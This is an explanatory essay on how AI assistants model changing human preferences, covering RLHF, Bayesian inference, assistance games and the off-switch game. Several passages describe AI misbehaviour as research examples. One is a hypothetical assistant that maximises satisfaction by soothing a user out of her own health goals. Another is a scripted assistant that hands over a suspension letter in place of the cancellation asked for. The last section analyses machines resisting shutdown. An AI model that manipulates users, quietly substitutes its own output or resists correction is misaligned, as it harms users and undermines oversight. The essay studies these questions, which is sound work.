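# How AI agents learn and represent human preferences that change over long interactions

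## One-off requests and lasting interactions

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language, and many now keep information about a person from one conversation to the next. An assistant that works with someone for months has to infer what that person wants, which can change during that time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would override an adult's decision about her own dinner, but placing the order would remove a safeguard she set up herself, presumably because she expected to make such a request.

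Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she goes on eating badly but ends up content. The Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified by this outcome. It is unclear whether to call such an assistant aligned, the field's word for a system that acts as people want it to.

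### Preferences, rewards and training

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or response above another. The preferences a person states, shows in behaviour and holds on reflection can differ. For example, Alice says she prefers healthy food but chooses burgers on a Friday night.

Computer scientists usually represent preferences with a reward function, a rule that gives each action or outcome a score, so that a system has something to optimise. For Alice the rule might give 5 points to a healthy dinner and take away 5 for a burger. A policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation it can meet ("if she asks for a burger, suggest soup"). The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which the scores count. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total

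$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, $R$ is the reward function and $H$ is the horizon. With $H = 1$ only the immediate score matters. With $H = 100$ the best policy may accept a poor score now in return for better ones later. Note that $R$ carries no time index. The formula scores step 90 by the same rule as step 1, which leaves no obvious place for Alice to change her mind. One could write her state of mind into $s_t$, but as Carroll and colleagues point out, that does not settle whose scores should count, and they propose a model in which the reward function itself can change.

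Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two steps. First, annotators look at a query $x$ with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward function $r$ to many of these choices. They commonly assume a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))})$, so people choose an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure usually yields one fixed reward function, which relies on two assumptions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the first, that a single model can represent many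 users by aggregating their preferences. Carroll and colleagues object to the second, that the function stays the same over time. Neither assumption does much harm in a simple one-off request, such as asking how long to boil an egg.

### Two kinds of interaction

People judge a transactional interaction by how well it handles the current request, and no information about the person carries over to the next one. A lasting interaction is a series of exchanges in which the system keeps information about the person and each exchange can affect later ones.

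Researchers have made similar distinctions, though usually with stricter criteria. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relationships" rather than "mere interactions" because some features of assistants can lead users to feel a connection or a commitment. Unlike a search engine that answers a single question, an assistant can hold long conversations, resume them over months and remember what the person said. Trust and intimacy between humans usually develop through this kind of repetition. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) takes three features of a relationship from social psychology: each party's behaviour affects how things turn out for the other, neither party can be replaced without loss, and past exchanges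 influence later ones. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other.

Kirk and colleagues hold that a relationship depends mainly on the user's perception. A lasting interaction, as defined above, requires only continuity, so an assistant that has managed someone's diary for a year qualifies even if that person feels nothing for it. This weaker requirement seems right here, since Alice's problem with the fast food does not depend on any affection for the software.

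When Kirk and colleagues wrote, most sessions with an AI system still started with no memory of earlier ones, but that has changed quickly. In 2025, OpenAI launched a feature that let ChatGPT remember all of a paying subscriber's past conversations (Engadget, *ChatGPT can now remember all your past conversations*). By June 2026, it was extending automatic memory across conversations to free accounts (Engadget, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). Kumari reported that July in *AI memory explained* that Apple, Google and Meta were also moving toward this kind of memory.

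### Where they differ

One-off requests and lasting interactions differ in what the system retains, how far into the future its effects reach, whether the person judging the result has changed by the end, how hard it is for the user to leave, and what an evaluation has to measure.

In a one-off exchange, the system starts from the message alone, while in a lasting one it also draws on a user model. This is whatever the system holds about the person and uses to shape its behaviour towards them, such as notes, a profile or old chats. With a user model, someone with a nut allergy has to mention it only once. But notes go out of date. An assistant with no record of Alice would order the burger, perhaps wrongly, but it could not be misled by something she said in March.

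A reply can also have effects further ahead than training takes into account. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out that RLHF mainly rewards the immediate reply, and that high scores at every turn need not add up to what the person wanted. In their example, a model helping with a magazine-style article drafts a decent introduction and a decent conclusion that don't fit together, when asking about tone would have improved the finished piece more. They instead score each reply by simulating the turns that might follow it, with a second language model playing the user. When 201 people wrote documents with the help of either this model or conventionally trained ones, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the new model and people spent 10.4% less time. But this method looks only a few turns ahead within one conversation, while eating habits form over months, and *Implicit Turn-Wise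 Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) still calls this kind of multi-turn training an open problem. Looking months ahead would not be a simple fix either, because a system with that much time can also raise its score by changing the person, as in the second version of Alice's story.

After a one-off exchange, the person who made the request judges the result, usually within a minute. In a lasting interaction, they may judge it months later, and by then they may have changed, partly because of the assistant. Kirk and colleagues call alignment under these conditions "a non-stationary target". They distinguish changes in what a person wants from changes in how the person perceives and rates what they get. Flattery, for example, could lead Alice to rate the assistant more generously without changing her wish to be healthy. People do sometimes approve later of being held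 to an earlier instruction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public accounts of AI use, including one from a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, in order to learn the architecture unaided. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Like Alice's case, this one involves an early rule and a later request that breaks it, so an assistant cannot tell from the order of the instructions alone which one to follow.

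A person can easily leave a one-off exchange by closing the tab and trying another service. Gabriel and colleagues describe two ways in which leaving a long-used assistant gets harder. In emotional dependence, the person finds it painful or even impossible to part with the system. In material dependence, parting causes practical problems. Their example is a visually impaired person who does not register for a programme that helps with getting around cities, because an assistant already does the job. If the developer then withdraws the feature, that person has neither the assistant's help nor the programme's. Something like emotional dependence appeared in early 2023, when the company Luka removed features from its Replika companions and users wrote of losing a best friend. Separate evidence is needed to show how common dependence is, but even the possibility makes developers' data harder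 to interpret, since a person who comes back every day may be satisfied or may just find it hard to leave.

Evaluators can judge a one-off exchange by grading the reply, but much of what matters in a lasting interaction is its later effect on the person. Gabriel and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" because existing tests assess the model almost exclusively. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) notes a gap in the research on people too, since the vast majority of studies of human-AI relations still cover a single session. It also reports that the quality of a session is distinct from how the relation grows across sessions, so adding up session scores would probably not help much to measure that growth.

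A user can complete a task with an assistant and still not get what they wanted. In an experiment by Yang, 360 people worked with an assistant on a letter promoting an investment, then decided to pull out and asked it for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and in one of six conditions it supplied a letter that only suspended the investment. In that condition, 75% of participants sent the letter. A test that checked only whether participants sent a letter would have counted all of those cases as successes.

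### One request in both settings

Take a more ordinary request than Alice's. An accountant asks an assistant whether she should quit her job.

In the one-off case, the assistant has only her message. In a good reply, it covers savings, notice period and other offers, asks what is driving the decision, and perhaps suggests that she sleep on it. She can judge most of that immediately. If she dislikes the reply, she can ask a friend or a different chatbot, and neither starts at a disadvantage compared with the assistant.

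Suppose an assistant has notes from eight months of conversations with a user. In February she complained about her manager. In April she said she wanted to stay until a promotion in the autumn, and she asked the assistant to talk her out of it if she ever tried to resign in anger. In October she asks whether she should quit. The notes could lead to a much better answer, because the assistant can bring up the promotion. But they could also mislead it, since she may have given up on the promotion in August without mentioning it, and it is hard to tell from a typed question whether she is angry.

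If the assistant spent the spring agreeing that the manager was unfair, because agreeable replies earn good ratings, then part of what now looks like her settled preference came from the assistant. If she has also stopped talking about work with her friends, she has less chance of hearing a second opinion. Whether the advice was good depends on how she sees it a year from now, and the advice will have influenced that view too. Grading only October's reply would miss almost all of these effects.

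### Borderline cases

Early exchanges in a very long chat affect later ones, even though the chat looks transactional because it carries nothing into the next. Yang tested this with ten rounds of conversation about an executive's decision to remove a senior employee. A simulated user then asked for a document that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate the employee after ten rounds mostly defending the removal. When the same requests came as the only message in a new chat, five models wrote the document all 130 times. After the ten rounds, those five and a sixth wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 wrote the document in all 45 of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4.

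When Claude did not deliver what the user asked for, it usually asked them to explain or reconsider the decision, which some users might welcome. These figures also come from one scenario with a simulated user, in a preprint by a single researcher, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use. Still, the difference from an empty chat is large enough to count a long chat as a lasting interaction while it continues, even if the user loses little by closing the window.

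When someone uses an assistant without memory every day, each exchange is transactional by definition because the system keeps nothing. The person still remembers the exchanges, forms habits and can lose skills. Frequent use alone does not make a relationship. Kirk and colleagues observe that people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones, which still mediate relationships with other people. *Private Etymology* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which Croes and Antheunis followed 118 participants through seven interactions over three weeks and found that repeated use did not automatically bring closeness.

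Attachment can also appear with hardly any history. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a therapist, in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Daily use of an assistant without memory can therefore be partly a lasting interaction for the person, even though the system keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The lack of memory prevents the assistant from acting on outdated notes, but also from detecting that a user has asked about quitting her job forty days in a row.

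A shop that keeps purchase records has a memory of its customers but few other features of a lasting interaction. If it uses the records only for refunds, they do not affect how it treats the customer, so they are not a user model and each sale remains a transaction. If it uses them to choose what to show the customer next, the relationship counts as a lasting interaction under the definition, though a thin one. Gabriel and colleagues remark that people tell much less to a shop owner they barely know than to a therapist. Customers can also usually go elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about recommendation systems, which hold a lot of information about people's digital lives, though most people feel no deep bond with them. Such systems can still change what people want, and Carroll and colleagues analyse them in the same framework as chat models.

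## What counts as a change of preference

Daniel's assistant orders him a coffee every morning. One Tuesday he types "tea today, please". That message has at least five possible explanations, and what the assistant should order on Wednesday depends on which one is right.

### Five explanations for one message

Daniel may prefer tea whenever he is sleepy, and he slept badly on Monday. In that case his preference depends on context and has not changed, although the assistant's record of it was incomplete. His orders would support this explanation if he chose tea after short nights and coffee after long ones, last year as well as this month.

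Or he may have read that coffee is bad for his blood pressure. He still wants a hot drink that won't harm him, but he no longer believes coffee is one. The natural test is to give him new information. If he goes back to coffee after his doctor tells him it is fine, his taste for it had not changed.

A quarrel with his sister could have left the user too miserable for his usual coffee. Moods pass, so the assistant can test this explanation by waiting. If it is right, he should return to coffee within days, even if he has learned nothing new and regardless of how well he sleeps.

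A coffee drinker who spends a month with friends who drink tea may come to like tea better. If the change in taste were lasting, he would keep ordering tea for months, however tired he was and whatever his mood. He would still order it after learning that coffee is better for his blood pressure than he had thought.

He may also have decided that it is wrong to buy coffee from growers who mistreat their workers. This is a change of values, and he might still enjoy the taste of coffee more. Much of the evidence for it would come from outside the café, since he would probably also start to care how his chocolate and clothes are made. He would regret a lapse rather than enjoy it as a treat.

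These explanations can overlap. Suppose Daniel has always cared about farm workers and only learned last week how some growers treat them. Then he has a new belief but the same values, and it would help to ask what he would have done had he known ten years ago. Carroll and colleagues mention a related dispute over whether changes in "derived" preferences should be treated differently from changes in "fundamental" ones. The assistant can also ask Daniel whether he wants tea only today or from now on, which would often be enough, though he may not know.

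Preference drift is any change over time in what a person prefers, whatever its cause. If Daniel comes to prefer tea to coffee because of a new belief, taste or value, his preference has drifted. Choosing tea on a sleepy morning is not drift if he has always preferred it when sleepy. A change caused by a bad mood is drift only in a weak sense because it is temporary, and an assistant that recorded "prefers tea" in his profile because of it would be wrong once the mood passed.

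Current methods for learning a reward function mostly do not separate these causes. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a method can infer from a weak chess player's moves that he is trying to lose, or from people's clicks that they prefer clickbait. They therefore say that the method learns a reward function for the person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, emotions and biases as well as preferences. They find it debatable whether someone's reward function has changed when he does not want a second breakfast, but a system that cannot represent fullness will register a change.

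### Preferences that people construct when asked

So far, Daniel has had a preference all along, and the only difficulty has been working out what it depended on. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it.

In the best-known of these experiments, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers at a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. One bet in a typical pair gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other, a long shot, gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. When gamblers chose between the bets, they picked each about equally often. When they named their lowest selling price for each bet, they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those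 who had chosen the bet they were more likely to win, 87% put the higher price on the long shot.

A person with such preferences can lose money without gambling. Suppose a man values the long shot at 10 chips and the likelier bet at 7, but prefers the likelier bet when he has to choose between them. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for 10, trade him the likelier bet for it, and then buy that bet back for 7, leaving him 3 chips poorer.

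The form of the question seems to cause much of the effect. When people price a gamble, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downward too little, because both are amounts of money. With non-cash prizes, such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A similar gap appears in a road safety problem that involves no gambling. When asked to choose between two programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen it.

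An assistant that learns from several kinds of feedback may mistake a change in its questions for a change in the user's preferences. If it asks a user to pick between two replies in March and to rate single replies in June, the answers may conflict even though nothing about the user has changed. Conflicting answers are better evidence that a preference has drifted when the assistant asked the same question both times.

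Slovic borrows a story about three baseball umpires to describe three views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, a preference is like body temperature, which people report with some error. The second calls them as they are, meaning that people know their preferences as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, meaning that people form preferences when asked. The experiments fit the third view best, and if it is right, there may be no "true" preference for a better question to uncover. Slovic and two co-authors therefore advised people who design surveys on environmental policy to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

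Slovic applies this idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Daniel has probably ordered enough hot drinks to know what he likes, while the accountant wondering whether to quit her job may well be working out her preference as she types. Preference reversals are also hard to remove. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit them with thirteen objections and still found them. Two later teams did eliminate them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can probably become more consistent through practice, but few people resign from jobs often enough to get that practice.

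A preference constructed for one decision may not outlast it. Simon (2008) found that shifts in people's preferences during decision-making had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change, even if the person thought hard about it.

Carroll and colleagues have similar doubts about a "true reward function", but for different reasons. One way to find it would be to correct for every bias in a person's feedback, but they cite proofs that learning such biases is impossible in general. Another would be to get feedback from the person while they are fully informed, calm and impartial, which nobody fully is. They expect systems will always have to work with learned reward functions that at least appear to change.

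Some answers are still better than others. Slovic judges a preference by whether the process behind it is transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. He cites the philosopher MacLean, who argued that a doctor explaining treatments helps to construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously but without dominating the patient. An assistant discussing the accountant's resignation is in much the same position.

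### The case that tastes never change

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, take nearly the opposite view. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes, usually because tastes are personal and beyond argument. The two economists propose a different reason, that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compare them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Their argument has four premises:

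1. People do not value the goods they buy for their own sake. They value things they produce from those goods with their own time, skill and knowledge, such as health, the enjoyment of music or social distinction.
2. Each of these things has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the person to produce, including time.
3. Experience and information change shadow prices. So do wages and the prices in shops.
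4. People consume more of a thing when its shadow price falls relative to others.

It follows that a person's behaviour can change a great deal while their ranking of the things they ultimately value stays fixed.

Take someone who listens to more classical music every year. The usual explanation is that she has acquired a taste for it. Stigler and Becker say instead that she has built up "consumption capital", meaning skill at appreciating music. In their model, the appreciation $M_j$ that she gets in period $j$ depends on her listening time $t_j$ and her skill $S_j$, and her skill depends on past appreciation and on education $E_j$:

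$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

The shadow price of one more unit of appreciation is then

$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{\partial M_j / \partial t_j} - A_j$$

where $w$ is the value of her time and $A_j$ is the value of the future time that today's listening will save her. Suppose an hour is worth 20 dollars to her. If she gets 2 units of appreciation from it as a beginner and 5 with experience, the cost per unit falls from 10 dollars to 4, leaving $A_j$ aside. She listens with more appreciation because it has become cheaper for her, and her taste for it is what it always was.

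Harmful addiction works in reverse. Using heroin now reduces a person's later capacity for euphoria, so the same level of euphoria takes more heroin. The person then settles for less euphoria, but if they cut back only a little, their heroin use still rises. Habits persist because gathering and applying new information takes effort. Advertising, on this account, changes what people believe a product will do for them rather than what they want.

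Stigler and Becker prefer to explain changes in behaviour by prices and incomes rather than by changes in taste. They argue that a change of taste can explain any behaviour, so inquiry stops there, whereas the rest of economic theory constrains explanations based on prices and incomes. They admit that their thesis has no direct proof and that they cannot say why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, but they ask readers to judge the thesis by its usefulness.

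This theory may make tastes stable by definition. If Daniel switches to tea and nothing else seems to have changed, one can always suppose that he has gained some unobserved skill at appreciating tea. But the theory does make some predictions, such as that a tax should cut consumption a lot for beneficial addictions and only a little for harmful ones. It also suggests a good habit for an assistant, which is to check for new information, costs or experience before concluding that someone's taste has changed.

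Stigler and Becker's account is less helpful for deciding what to order, because the tastes they hold fixed are very general and an assistant has to act on specific ones. Daniel wants tea whether he has a new taste or more tea-drinking capital.

### Whose evaluation a fixed function uses

A programmer could follow Stigler and Becker by using one permanent reward function that takes the person's state as an input, so that her scores can change without the function changing. Alice's earlier scores, 5 for a healthy dinner and minus 5 for a burger, might apply while she is worried about her health, and the burger's score might rise to 8 once her assistant has reassured her.

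Carroll and colleagues think that this leaves the hard question open, and Alice's scores show why. Over ten dinners, healthy food for a worried Alice earns 50 points. Burgers for a soothed Alice earn 80 if her soothed state sets the scores and minus 50 if her worried state does. Both totals come from the same fixed function, so someone still has to decide which state to score by. The most straightforward reading scores each dinner by her state at the time, which favours soothing her. But the mathematics doesn't require that reading, and adopting it is a substantive choice about whose evaluation should govern.

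The same difficulty arises with beliefs. If the assistant convinces Alice that burgers are harmless, Stigler and Becker would say she has new, false information but the same tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one could score outcomes as she would if her beliefs were correct, so that the system cannot gain by deceiving her. That may be a good rule, but it too picks one version of Alice over another. Whether she is described as having a new reward function or as being in a new state hardly matters for predicting what she will eat. The description does matter for deciding what an assistant should do to her state, although it doesn't settle that question.

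### Thirteen weeks of ratings

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data on how often people's preferences change in ordinary life. They were building a test of whether AI models notice such changes, and the models they tried often failed to. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and gathered 83,024 ratings. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as spicy food or crowded places, and others concerned values, such as taking risks or making personal sacrifices to help others.

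Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey they said whether it had happened and rated the six again. Li and colleagues had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, up or down. By that standard, 17.5% of events changed preferences (95% interval 13.2–21.9%), and the ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

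Three points is a demanding threshold. On a seven-point scale, any move that large starts at the neutral midpoint, ends there or crosses it, so it is more than a slight cooling of enthusiasm. The result depends heavily on this choice:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events with two to five such moves |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

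The rule also leaves out events after which only one rating moved, or all six did. A holiday that left someone with a new love of spicy food but changed nothing else would not count. 17.5% is therefore not the share of events that change at least one preference. Li and colleagues chose the range to match their simulated users, whose preferences change two to five at a time.

Some of these moves are probably noise, since people give different answers when they are tired or read a question carelessly. The estimate leaves out delayed and cancelled plans, so it does not show how many ratings would have moved anyway. By a rough calculation, if each rating independently had a 5% chance of moving three points from noise alone, about 3% of events would meet the standard. With a 13% chance, noise would produce the entire 17.5%. Noise is probably not independent across ratings, because a bad mood can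 lower several at once, which makes clusters of moves more likely. The researchers also collected ratings around cancelled plans, which would make a good comparison.

Two weeks is also too short to separate a lasting change of taste from fresh enthusiasm, especially when some events were still under way. Participants chose the six preferences because they expected the event to affect them, which should make the figure higher than it would be for preferences picked at random. Almost all participants were under 40, and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may rate things differently from most people. The 17.5% figure seems usable for its original purpose, setting roughly how often a simulated user's preferences change, but it is an unreliable estimate for people in general.

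At each survey, participants also predicted their own future ratings. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin had earlier described a "projection bias", in which people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. If participants show this bias, their predictions should be closer to their current ratings than their later ratings were. Li and colleagues present the predictions as data for testing this directly, not as evidence that the bias exists. The result would matter for requests like Alice's, because someone who tells an assistant to refuse her future orders is relying on a prediction of what she will want.

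## Learning a preference the system is unsure of

Most learning methods start from the simpler case in which a user's preference is fixed but unknown to the system. Real preferences drift, and many of the methods that allow for change build on this case.

### From choices to beliefs

The system starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each preference the user might have. It also needs a choice model, which says how likely a person with a given preference is to pick each option. After each choice, Bayes' rule combines the two. If $\theta$ stands for the preference and $c$ for the choice, then

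$$P(\theta \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(c \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Suppose an assistant shows a user a short and a long answer to each question. She picks the short one with probability 0.8 if she prefers brevity and 0.3 if she prefers detail. The assistant starts by treating the two preferences as equally likely. After one short pick, its estimate of the probability that she prefers brevity rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, and after a second it rises to 88%. Three short picks have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if she prefers brevity and 0.3³ = 0.027 if she prefers detail, so the estimate becomes 0.512/(0.512 + 0.027), or 95%. If she then picks a long answer, the estimate falls to 84%.

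This calculation counts every pick as separate evidence. If she picked three short answers because she was reading on her phone that afternoon, they provide little more evidence than one pick would, and 95% is too high. The calculation also assumes that her preference is fixed, so it adjusts slowly when her preference changes. If she picked short answers 20 times and then came to prefer detail, she would have to pick 16 long answers in a row before the assistant's estimate favored detail.

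The 0.8 and 0.3 have to come from somewhere. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, describe a common choice model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option $b$ grows exponentially with its value $Q(b)$:

$$P(b) \propto e^{\beta Q(b)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always picking the better option. She makes mistakes most often when the options' scores are close. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF, in which the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the example, a user who prefers brevity scores the short answer about 1.4 points above the long one, and a user who prefers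 detail scores it about 0.8 points below.

### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to whole courses of action. It looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for good behaviour. It usually assumes the observed behaviour is optimal or close to it.

A single action often has many possible explanations. Kleine Büning and colleagues consider a person walking through a maze towards a target that the machine does not know. One route is consistent with many targets, but if the machine can unlock doors, it can change the maze and see which way the person goes next. In their experiments, a machine that chose its mazes like this estimated the reward function much better than one that watched the person in a fixed maze. An assistant could similarly vary the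 answers it offers, although controlling what a person sees may also change what they prefer.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning may learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of adopting it as its own. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person is an expert working alone, but someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows where the spare beans are or what to do when the pot boils over. If she tries to teach, she will act differently, and the method will misinterpret her actions.

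### The assistance game

Their alternative is now usually known as an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, who act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ describing what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$. The machine has only a prior over it, and $\theta$ stays fixed throughout the game. Together the players try to maximise

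$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the machine, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. No rule tells the person to teach or the machine to ask questions. Both happen when they raise the shared reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the teaching with an example in which a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, but this could lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but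 the robot can infer that she values the two kinds about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth about 4 more.

Asking the user a question can be worthwhile even if it annoys them. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for writing a report of the right length and nothing for the wrong length, and loses 1 point for the annoyance of asking. If the user is equally likely to want a short or a long report, guessing earns 5 points on average and asking earns 9. Once the user has chosen short reports three times and the assistant is 95% sure they prefer them, guessing earns 9.5 on average, so the assistant should stop asking. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF's focus on single replies tends to discourage such questions.

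Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the problem reduces to one planner whose decisions depend only on the current situation and the machine's belief about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, researchers could solve only small games, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

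### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger game, a simplified version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint the assistant cannot see. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain a point when either places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point for a mistake.

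A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, mostly failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of four PPO versions built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero, which extends the chess and Go program AlphaZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which of the assistant's moves are promising and how many points will follow. The program then simulates many sequences of moves and picks a good one. Working with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block actions from 200 to 158.

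The assistant's performance depended heavily on the model of the human used to train it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of human players. Two of them, one trained to approximate Boltzmann rationality and one that aimed for the best possible play, predicted real players badly and built houses far too fast, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. A better model combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions. These results suggest that the Boltzmann formula describes long stretches of behaviour poorly, though it may be a reasonable account of a choice between two answers.

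In one study, 16 people each built a house alone, then rebuilt it with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, an expert human player scored 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1, and an assistant trained by imitation, as chatbots are before RLHF, 1.7. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They also liked how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

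These results are good evidence that large assistance games are solvable. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because people can't easily rate single moves such as a step to the left. The accountant who asks whether to resign may also have nothing like the finished blueprint that a house has. The researchers only sketch how to train a chat model this way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. How well this worked for real users would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled them.

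### Why an uncertain machine might accept correction

A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In the game, a robot can act without consulting a person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

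The same choice could face the accountant's assistant if it had drafted her resignation letter and could send it without asking. The argument then has four premises:

1. The assistant's only aim is to do what is best for her by her own preferences.
2. It thinks that sending the letter might be good for her and might be bad.
3. She knows which it is, and will stop the letter if and only if sending it would be bad.
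4. Waiting for her answer costs nothing.

It follows that the assistant should wait. If $U$ is the value to her of sending the letter and not sending it is worth 0, then waiting gains

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

compared with the better of the other two options. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Say it is 90% sure that sending is worth 10 points to her, with a 10% chance that it would cost her 20. Sending at once is worth 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because she stops the letter in the cases where it would hurt her. So the assistant should defer to her even though it is fairly confident.

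The third premise is a strong assumption, because people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $9 - 11e$, so the assistant does better by sending the letter at once when $e$ is above about 18%. If it is 99% sure that sending is good, the limit falls to about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine sometimes shouldn't defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to two probabilities, one for the machine's belief and one for the person's rationality. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)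 proves that when the person is not fully rational, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee it.

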